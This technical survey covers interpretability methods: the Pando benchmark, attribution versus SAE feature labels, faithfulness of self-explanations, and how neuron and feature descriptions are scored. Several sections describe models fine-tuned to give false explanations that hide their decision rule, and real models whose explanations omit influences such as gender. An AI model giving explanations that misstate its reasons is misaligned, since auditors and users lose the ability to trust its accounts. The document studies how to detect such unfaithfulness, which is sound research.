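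Recovering a tree requires knowing its thresholds and branches as well as its fields. A tree that uses four fields contains 15 tests, and ten examples can't determine all of them. For these trees, RelP raised the field score from 34.0 to 56.7 but raised accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 (guessing would give about 50). With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about ten points in the settings without truthful explanations.

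Results for a single model also vary a lot between runs. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports five runs of the RelP procedure on a model with a three-field rule. GPT-5.1 never found the rule, and the accuracy of its attempts ranged from 47% to 87%. On a model with a one-field rule, all five attempts were right. Half of the two-field trees examined in the paper gave the same answers as a one-field rule, because random trees often have branches that make no difference. The number of fields in a tree therefore overstates how hard some rules are.

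Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that nearly matches RelP's accuracy without using the model's internals or its explanations. The program generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and takes a vote among the rest. Its accuracy was 77.1% in the condition without explanations and 78.5% in the one with false explanations, compared with 78.7% for RelP. The program has an advantage because it considers only trees, while GPT-5.1 isn't told that the rule is a tree. Still, better reasoning about the examples could apparently provide much of RelP's gain in accuracy. RelP has a clearer lead in identifying the fields, where the program scored 68.0 and 70.7.

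The team also had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for a better method. It tested 78 versions of the procedure in about 25 hours. The best version combined RelP with the model's explanation. If one field clearly had the highest attribution, this version began the model's reply with that field, as in "yes, because the price". It also built simple candidate rules from the top fields. On car-buying models without explanations, accuracy rose from RelP's 80.7% to 82.7% and the field score from 80.1 to 85.0. With false explanations, accuracy rose by less than a point. Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from combining attribution with prompting.

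### A limit on what a tool can add

An internal tool can't help much if the model has already explained its rule. Zhong and colleagues prove a version of this. Let X be a new input, Y the model's answer to it, D the labelled examples, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the evidence in brackets, which also sees X:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

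The term I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If I is zero, the tool can't improve the best prediction. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the tool can improve it by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points.

The proof starts from the best guess, which is right with probability ½ + |p − ½| when the evidence gives "yes" a probability of p. A tool can improve on this only by changing p, so the average gain is no larger than the average change in p. Pinsker's inequality limits each change to the square root of half the divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average divergence is the mutual information, and the square root is concave, so the average gain is at most the square root of half the mutual information.

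This is why the benchmark controls the explanations. If a model would reveal its rule when asked, researchers who never ask it could credit an internal tool with a discovery that didn't require access to the internals. The team calls this the elicitation confounder.

However, the bound applies to the best possible predictor, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. Even if the mutual information is zero, a tool could help GPT-5.1 by highlighting a pattern already in the ten examples. The voting program shows that such patterns exist. RelP's gain of 4.7 points therefore doesn't prove that gradients supplied information missing from the examples, and a tool that brings no gain may still contain information that GPT-5.1 didn't use.

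### What the scores respond to

To find out why some tools helped, the team examined the scores directly. For the 80 car-buying models without explanations, they gave each of the five two-valued fields a score from each tool. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores three factors could account for: which field it was, what value it had and whether the model's rule used it. The share of variation explained is

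R² = 1 − (variation left over / total variation)

Suppose a tool always gives "brand" a score of 10 and "colour" a score of 2, whatever the rule. The identity of the field then explains all the variation, and the scores are useless for finding the rule. If the tool instead gives 10 to any field in the rule and 2 to any other, membership of the rule explains all of it. The team added the factors in order, so each column shows what a factor explains beyond the ones to its left:

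| Source of the score | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, by activation | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE features, by distinctiveness | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens converts the running vector at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. These scores mostly reflect which field names the model tends to predict anyway. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track the decision, while the other tools mostly track the model's representation of the task.

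A second test supports the result for gradients. For each field, the team calculated the probability that the field's score is higher in a model whose rule uses it than in one whose rule doesn't. Over all ten fields, this probability averaged 0.90 for RelP and 0.85 for the plain gradient, while the SAE scores did no better than chance, at 0.50 or 0.51.

Even good attribution scores need some interpretation. One model output "yes" only for used cars, and for one input RelP scored "condition" highest at 7.9, with "price" close behind at 6.8. But across all the models, "price" averages 7.3 even when the rule doesn't use it, while "condition" averages only 2.5. Prices probably score higher because scores are summed over tokens and prices contain more digits. Only "condition" stands out against these averages, but GPT-5.1 didn't have them.

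### Why the SAE labels did not help

The SAE tool's failure is the result most relevant to component descriptions. The tool ranked features by their gradient attribution to the answer and gave GPT-5.1 the top features with their Neuronpedia labels. Accuracy with the tool was at or slightly below the baseline in all three settings. The plain gradient on the same ten inputs added 2.6 to 2.9 points, so useful information was lost between the gradient and the labels.

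For the used-car input, the top labels in the first layer were about code structure, structured data and lists. In the last layer, they were about artistic expressions, legal standards and scientific terminology, and one feature had no description. None of the labels shown for those layers suggests that the model's behavior depends on whether a car is used.

Poor labels are the most obvious possible cause, since labels written from exemplars are often a weak guide to what a feature does to the output. They also affect the variance decomposition, because the SAE scores in that analysis count features whose labels mention a field. Among the features chosen by gradient, such mentions were rare, averaging 0.2 per field when the rule didn't use the field and 0.3 when it did. The tool's near-zero row in the table therefore shows that the labels seldom named the fields. It doesn't support the team's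 suggestion that SAE features fail to break down the gradient well, since the features might have carried the right information under unhelpful labels.

Better labels might not be enough, though. Another version of the tool kept only features whose labels contained relevant words, such as "brand" or "price". For the used-car input, this gave labels such as "describing condition", but also labels about the BMW brand and vehicle safety. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the baseline. A feature for a car's condition is active whenever the text mentions the condition, so its label doesn't show whether the model uses that information. But this version ranked features by how distinctive their activations were instead of using the gradient, so no version combined relevant labels with evidence of the features' effect on the answer.

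Another possible cause is that the public SAEs were trained on the original Gemma, not the fine-tuned copies. If fine-tuning created a new direction for "this car qualifies", the SAEs might split it among many unrelated features, and the labels would look random. In a personal recap, also called *Pando*, one team member attributes the choice of public SAEs mainly to cost and fairness. They also worried that training new SAEs on the task would reveal extra examples of the model's answers.

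The team tried to reduce this mismatch by mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, but the SAE tool still gave no reliable gain. On a ten-point chat benchmark, the original Gemma scored 7.5, the unmixed models scored between 5.9 and 6.7, and the few mixed models that Wang and colleagues checked scored between 4.6 and 6.0. Mixing had evidently not kept the models close to the original, so the test is less informative than it seems. An SAE trained on a fine-tuned model would be a more direct test.

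The selection step could also be responsible. The tool chose features by their effect on the difference between "yes" and "no", which in late layers favours features that help produce the answer over those that represent the input. It listed about 20 features in each of 26 layers, or roughly 5,000 labels for the ten inputs, while the plain gradient tool gave ten field scores per input. Other ways of choosing features did no better. Keeping only features with relevant labels still left about 137 of the roughly 520 listed for one input.

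GPT-5.1 also couldn't determine from the labels and attributions which input field had activated a feature. A feature's label describes what usually activates it, and its attribution gives its effect on the answer. Input attributions for each feature would identify the field. They might show, for example, that a feature labelled "artistic expressions" responds to "used" in these inputs, in which case its label would hardly matter.

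The attribution graph contains such links and still gave no gain. But the team filtered the graph by its labels and cut it to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's limit, so this isn't a clean test of the idea. The experiments can't separate the possible causes, but the missing link seems at least as plausible as bad labels, because the plain gradient succeeded by pointing to named fields, without describing what happened inside the model.

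### How well the planted models represent ordinary ones

The benchmark makes the task easier for attribution because each field corresponds to a few visible tokens, so a score on those tokens is already close to the answer. For this reason, the recap recommends trusting the negative results more than the positive ones. A rule about something that no single phrase expresses, such as whether a customer seems impatient, would be harder to read from token scores.

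The training method may matter too. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how well interpretability tools work on models with planted behaviours depends strongly on how those models were trained. Wang and colleagues tested this on 80 of the car-buying models without explanations. They retrained each one on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which kept it closer to the original Gemma, and reran nine tools. The logit lens improved most on models that recovered most of their general ability. The SAE tool showed no significant relationship of this kind.

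In the setting without explanations, some of the weakness of self-explanation may come from damage to the model's ability to hold a conversation. In one example, a released model gave no reason when the researchers began its reply with "yes, because", while the retrained version gave one.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's statement about its sources can fail. An omission leaves out information that influenced the answer, and a false attribution names information that didn't. Pando's false explanations always do both, whereas an ordinary model might occasionally do either.

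Training a model to be faithful is easy in Pando because the researchers chose the rule and could write the correct explanation in advance. For ordinary models, the correct explanation isn't known in advance. As *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out, whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the model's decisions change under intervention, so the correct explanation can change as training changes the model.

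Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how informative explanations are without any special training. They asked 18 models to make decisions about people described by a few fields, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A panel of five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation of the first. The gain is a share of the possible improvement:

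normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. For Pando, the same formula gives about 0.33 for truthful explanations, 0.06 for models with no explanation training and −0.08 for false explanations. The comparison is rough because Pando's predictor had ten examples and very short explanations, but it suggests ordinary explanations are much closer to Pando's truthful setting than to its false one.

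The explanations are still sometimes badly wrong. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

In most of the cases Mayne and colleagues examined, misleading explanations weren't especially associated with sensitive traits. For income predictions, changes in education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while changes in sex and race didn't. Individual explanations can still mislead about such traits. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* describes a question about which of two job candidates is good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answer depended partly on gender, but its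 explanation gave gender no importance. Attribution would be most useful in cases like this, where the model's account leaves out something an auditor needs to know.

### Attributions turned into sentences

Pando gives attributions to GPT-5.1 as numbers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, instead turned attributions into sentences and compared them with explanations that models wrote themselves. Their attributions come from MExGen, which uses perturbation rather than gradients. It alters parts of a passage and measures how the probability of the model's original answer changes.

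They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Both questions in a pair concern the same passage. GPT-5 mini receives the first question, the model's answer and an explanation of that answer, then predicts how the model will answer the second question. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation adds to the share of exactly correct predictions:

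| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence by attribution, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

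The quoted sentences did much better than the models' after-the-fact explanations but worse than their step-by-step reasoning. For Llama, the sentence with the highest attribution helped far more than a random one, which added only 4.5 points. Hong and Roth take this as evidence that the attribution itself carries useful information.

A simpler explanation for part of these gains is that GPT-5 mini gets information about the passage, which its prompts, as printed in the appendix, don't include. An explanation that quotes the passage can therefore help GPT-5 mini answer the second question without revealing anything about the model. The sentence that answers one question may also be more likely than a random sentence to help with another. According to the reasoning in one example, the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but not an Eastern one. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted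 that the model would give no answer when asked when the Eastern office was founded.

The other experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Reasoning from a different model helped nearly as much as the model's own. For predicting Llama's answers, Qwen's reasoning added 22.8 points and Llama's own added 24.0. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part comes from information specific to the model.

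They also trained a small student model to imitate each model's answers, with or without also training on its explanations. When the student could read the passage, the quoted sentences brought almost no benefit (between −1.0 and 0.2 points), while step-by-step reasoning still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. This is a different kind of test, since the student sees the explanations only during training, but it gives little reason to think that the quoted sentences revealed much about how the models work.

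The wording of an explanation also had a surprisingly large effect. Adding the top word to the quoted sentence cut Llama's gain almost in half, even though it removed no information, and rewording the evidence more fluently nearly eliminated the gain. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead of GPT-5 mini, the gain from quoting the top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning remained at 17.9, so the advantage of reasoning is more robust than the ranking of the other explanations.

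These results don't necessarily contradict Pando, where attribution beat the model's explanation unless the model had learned to be truthful, because the two studies test different things. In Pando, the rule is in the model's weights, and false explanations are designed to hide it. In the reading test, the answer is in the passage, and the models weren't trained to misrepresent how they found it. Reasoning before an answer can also influence that answer, whereas Pando elicits explanations afterward.

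The studies also differ in their unit of attribution. A single word such as "Arthur" reveals little about how a model will answer another question. In Pando, the tool adds up token scores within named fields and repeats this for ten inputs, so GPT-5.1 can detect that the same field matters repeatedly. Neither study tests whether written attributions for a single component would help someone predict that component's behavior.

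## What is lost between attribution scores and a sentence

The losses are easiest to see in a case with a known answer. Suppose a researcher runs the imaginary "capital" component on 100 invented texts. In 10 of them, "capital" follows the name of a US state. In another 30, the word appears without a state name, and 12 of these texts name another place, such as France. The other 60 don't contain the word. The component is active only on the first 10.

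Any description of the component predicts which texts will activate it. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that do activate the component. Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the description. F1 combines the two with the same formula as Pando's field score.

| Description | Texts that fit it | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "capital" | 40 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 | 70% |
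| "Capital" after Texas | 2 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 | 92% |
| "Capital" after any place name | 22 | 45% | 100% | 0.63 | 88% |
| "Capital" after a US state | 10 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Activations alone suggest the first sentence. Input attributions for the two Texas texts suggest the second, if the explainer takes them literally. Attributions for all ten texts highlight Texas, Ohio, Georgia and so on, which fits both the third and the fourth.

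Only the inactive texts about places like France rule out the third description. Attribution can't help much with those. If the component ends in a ReLU and its activation is zero, its gradient is usually zero too, so every token gets a score of zero. To write the exact sentence, the explainer needs attributions for active texts and activations for similar but inactive texts.

### From a few texts to a rule

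An explainer has to infer how far a pattern extends beyond the texts in its prompt. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured how often GPT-4 got this wrong. The team sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them in sentences. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the description.

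The descriptions tested were among the best available at the time, but their precision averaged 0.64 and their recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. One neuron, described as responding to four-digit years, was active on "1959" but not on "2003". Another, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

The test counted any activation above zero, which made high recall harder to achieve. OpenAI had offered the descriptions mainly as accounts of each neuron's strongest activations, so some of the missed cases were probably weak activations. The low threshold doesn't explain the poor precision, because it makes a text more likely to count as active.

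The team also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that affect the output. On a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced the activations of selected neurons with their values from the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023. If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their GPT-4 descriptions changed the answer about as often as random neurons. Number-related descriptions did somewhat better.

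Neurons selected by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did much better than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect. So the activations contained information about which neurons mattered, and the descriptions had lost it. The comparison favours the activations, though, because the team calculated them on the test prompts. The team also found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so part of the failure may come from using neurons as the unit of analysis.

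Those results concern a 2019 model and a 2023 explainer, and later pipelines produce better descriptions. But *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) still found that descriptions of SAE features tended to be too broad. Testing the descriptions on sentences that did not activate the feature but closely resembled those that did, like the France texts in the invented example, exposed errors more effectively.

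Labels for abstract behaviour are especially easy to apply too broadly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested supposed "reasoning" features by inserting tokens into texts and by having a language model search for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that such features can track simpler cues that tend to accompany reasoning. In such cases, a label that named the cue would be more accurate.

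### How the tokens combine

Even perfectly accurate scores can leave the rule open, because they don't show how tokens work together. Let x₁ be 1 if a text contains "capital" and x₂ be 1 if it names a US state, and compare two invented components:

- a = x₁x₂, which needs both
- a = (x₁ + x₂) / 2, which responds to either

When both inputs are 1, both components have an activation of 1, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each input a score of 0.5 for either component. The scores are identical, but the components respond differently to a text that contains "capital" and no state, where the first has an activation of 0 and the second has an activation of 0.5.

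To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove the tokens separately and together:

interaction = a(both) − a(first only) − a(second only) + a(neither)

This is 1 for the first component and 0 for the second. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs to test, which is too many for routine use. Attribution could narrow the search to the five highest-scoring tokens, which form only ten pairs.

Pando offers some evidence that this loss matters in practice, since RelP helped GPT-5.1 far more with naming the right fields than with predicting decisions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) recounts a 2024 proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing on some tasks, such as identifying which features a model relies on spuriously.

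A sentence can express combinations that scores can't, but the sentences explainers write often don't. More than 30% of OpenAI's 2023 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Another reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. The paper on the 2023 test therefore suggests writing descriptions in something like a programming language. This would make the rule precise, but someone would still have to find the rule.

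### Several uses under one description

Now suppose that six of the component's ten active texts are about state capitals and four contain chess notation. The explanation "'Capital' after a US state" still has a precision of 100%, but its recall falls to 60%. Averaging the attribution scores over all ten texts makes things worse, because state names and chess moves both appear in the average with nothing to show that they never activate the component together.

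The obvious remedy is to write several descriptions of a component. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a component's activations and convert each text into a vector that represents its meaning. They divide the vectors into five clusters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro describes the 20 most strongly activating texts in each cluster.

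Their score, AUROC, is the proportion P from FADE's clarity formula: how often a text written from the description activates the component more strongly than a random text. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages:

| Components | Best single-description method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 (OpenAI) | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat version, neurons | 0.59 (Choi and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.71 |
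| GPT-2 Small, SAE features | 0.57 (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, SAE features | 0.62 (Neuronpedia) | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, but picking the best of five scores inflates it, as picking the best of 20 inflated ADAG's scores. If the texts behaved independently, the score of a completely irrelevant description tested on ten texts would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five such scores would average about 0.61. The results for SAE features aren't clearly above that, but the neuron results are, so many neurons probably have at least one use that a single description misses or blurs.

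PRISM gives readers all five descriptions, and for Llama the average one is barely better than chance. The test also doesn't measure recall (how much of the component's activity the five descriptions cover together), which a list of descriptions should improve.

Two of PRISM's design choices may especially hurt its descriptions of SAE features. PRISM selects texts by their average activation over 512 tokens, so a feature that is strongly active on one word looks weak. It also always makes five clusters, even for a feature with one use. Increasing the number of clusters improved the best description but made the average one worse. CircuitLens doesn't fix the number of groups, but it also sometimes splits a single concept into several groups.

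A small human study suggests that PRISM can at least detect the problem. For each of eight components, seven people rated how closely related its descriptions were to each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave one polysemantic GPT-2 XL neuron 0.40, close to the 0.38 from PRISM's own similarity measure.

### Errors in the scores, and answers to a different question

Everything so far assumes correct attributions, but gradients can fail even on functions as simple as min(x, 1). Nguyen measured a less familiar failure in OLMoE, a small public mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many MLPs in a layer, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can suddenly choose different experts, and the gradient doesn't capture this jump.

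The scores should add up to the change in the logit, but the median discrepancy was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held the router's choices fixed, the discrepancy fell steadily to 17% at 200 steps. An explainer given the original scores could not detect the problem.

The token ranking was still useful. In a test that deletes tokens in order of their scores, it beat random orderings for 91% of the model's predictions. This is reassuring for descriptions, which depend more on which tokens rank highest than on whether the scores add up. However, Nguyen tested attributions for output tokens, and attributions for a component's activation could behave differently.

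Correct scores can also mislead when they measure something other than what the reader wants to know. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The model's own words "Le chien est" may get most of the attribution for "noir", because they help to predict what comes next. To find which part of the request led to "noir", the reader needs a calculation that gives scores only to words in the prompt, where "black" should rank first.

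An "attribution contract" makes the question explicit by specifying five things:

- the number that the scores explain, such as a logit or a probability
- what the calculation holds fixed
- which output it concerns
- how the model generates its output
- which inputs can receive a score

Changing any of these can change the scores considerably. On 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. When Nguyen held the model's words fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens correlated at just 0.63 with the original ranking, and about half of the top five changed. Switching between a token's logit, probability and log probability also reordered the tokens, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

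For components, the choice of whether to include the model's own words in the attribution matters most when the texts come from conversations. Suppose a user asks about Dallas, and the model writes "Texas has its capital in Austin". Much of the "capital" component's activation would come from the model's own word "Texas", and a description that mentions US states would be correct. But a researcher who wants to know what in the user's message activated the component would need the answer "Dallas". Web texts don't raise this problem, because the model didn't write any of the words.

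### Three readings of a low score

When a description scores poorly, people usually assume the explainer did a bad job, and many cases support this. In several experiments, agents that tested and revised descriptions found better ones for the same features.

A second possibility is that the component has no good short description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found direct evidence of this with a test that uses no descriptions. They gave 15 short texts that activate a feature to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate it.

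One study examined an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Human raters compared texts with a feature's known activating texts, without knowing where each one came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the known ones, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

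One known cause is feature absorption. A general feature for mathematics may stay inactive on texts about algebra because a more specific feature activates on them instead. Similarly, the "capital" component might respond to every state except Texas. A researcher could add that exception to the description, but no short description would be accurate for a feature with twenty such exceptions. The problem seems to be worse in larger SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million.

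Still, only about 6% of the high-scoring features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, so this reading can't explain most low scores. The 6% figure may be too low, because the team discarded 79% of the features they sampled. Some were too rare, and others stopped responding when the text was cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. The second filter removes features that depend on more distant text, which input attributions should be most useful for explaining.

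The same study also supports the first reading. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the example texts in the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions being too general.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that some features have no simple description. It proves that stricter limits on how many concepts share a feature make an SAE reconstruct the model's vectors less accurately or use more active features. An SAE trained only for accuracy and sparsity may therefore do best when some of its features each represent several concepts.

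The remaining possibility is that the test is at fault. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They started with the correct labels for which inputs fit a description. In one check, they randomly removed half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the other, they added enough wrong positives to double the total, which imitates one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which it did:

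| Score | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| AUROC of the type PRISM uses | 53% | 100% |

Correlation works well on evenly sampled inputs, but with OpenAI's mixture of top and random texts, it often misses that a description is too broad. PRISM's score can miss that a description is too narrow. For example, "'Capital' after Texas" would score very well because every text written from that description activates the component. FADE's clarity measure probably has the same weakness as PRISM's score.

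Some scores fail mainly because components are rarely active. Suppose a component is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the description's positive predictions are wrong, but its accuracy is 99.9%. Its F1 score is only 0.67, which reflects the errors much better.

Scores can also be unreliable from one run to the next. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 SAE features per experiment in two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as

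reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within the same feature)

A reliability of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the random draw of activating texts changed, reliability was between −0.08 and 0.35 for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores vary no more between features than they do for the same feature across draws. For all but fuzzing, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

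Rewording the descriptions reduced reliability much less. Simulation and detection had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.93 in that test, though fuzzing was again unreliable. Averages were also steadier than individual scores, so comparing two methods over hundreds of features can still be informative, but one low score is weak evidence about a particular feature.

van der Ben and colleagues report that the descriptions themselves stayed similar while the scores changed, which points to the test as the cause. Their similarity measures compare general meaning, however, and might treat "after Texas" and "after a US state" as nearly the same. Part of the instability could therefore come from small but important changes in the descriptions.

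### Telling the three readings apart

A researcher can first check the test itself by scoring the same description on several new samples of text. If the score changes a lot, it can't support a conclusion about the description or the component. The texts should include near misses, and the researcher should check that the score ranks a correct description first for components whose function is already known. Oikarinen and colleagues ran this ranking check on neurons such as those in the last layer of a classifier, each of which stands for a known category. On a scale where 1 means that every correct description outranks every wrong one, correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 when the sample combined the inputs that activate the neuron most with random ones.

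If the score is stable, the next step is to write one set of new texts from the description and another from the exemplars:

| Texts written from the description | Texts written from the exemplars | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activate the component | Activate the component | The description is precise, but it may be too narrow |
| Don't activate it | Activate it | The description is poor |
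| Don't activate it | Don't activate it, though people can't tell them from the exemplars | There is no short description, or everyone has missed a condition |

In the first case, the researcher still has to measure recall on natural texts, which would expose "'capital' after Texas".

Input attributions could help with the last case. If a kind of token repeatedly scores high in the exemplars but is missing from the failed texts, the component has a condition that a better sentence could include. If adding those tokens doesn't activate the component, and further descriptions each cover only a few more texts, the component probably has no short description. None of these studies has combined the tests in this way.

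*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making some of these distinctions across thousands of features. For each feature, the system shows a researcher 20 activating texts, descriptions by three language models, and three scores for each description. If the texts share a pattern that all three descriptions miss, the researcher attributes the poor descriptions to the explainers. If the texts have no visible pattern and the descriptions disagree, the researcher attributes the poor descriptions to the feature. A separate stage compares pairs of features to find concepts that the SAE has divided arbitrarily. The researcher labels a small sample by hand, and a classifier extends those labels to the other features.

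In a case study, three experts used the system on 16,384 SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. But the texts they saw highlighted activations, not input attributions. A feature with a distant cause could therefore seem to have no pattern, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had none.
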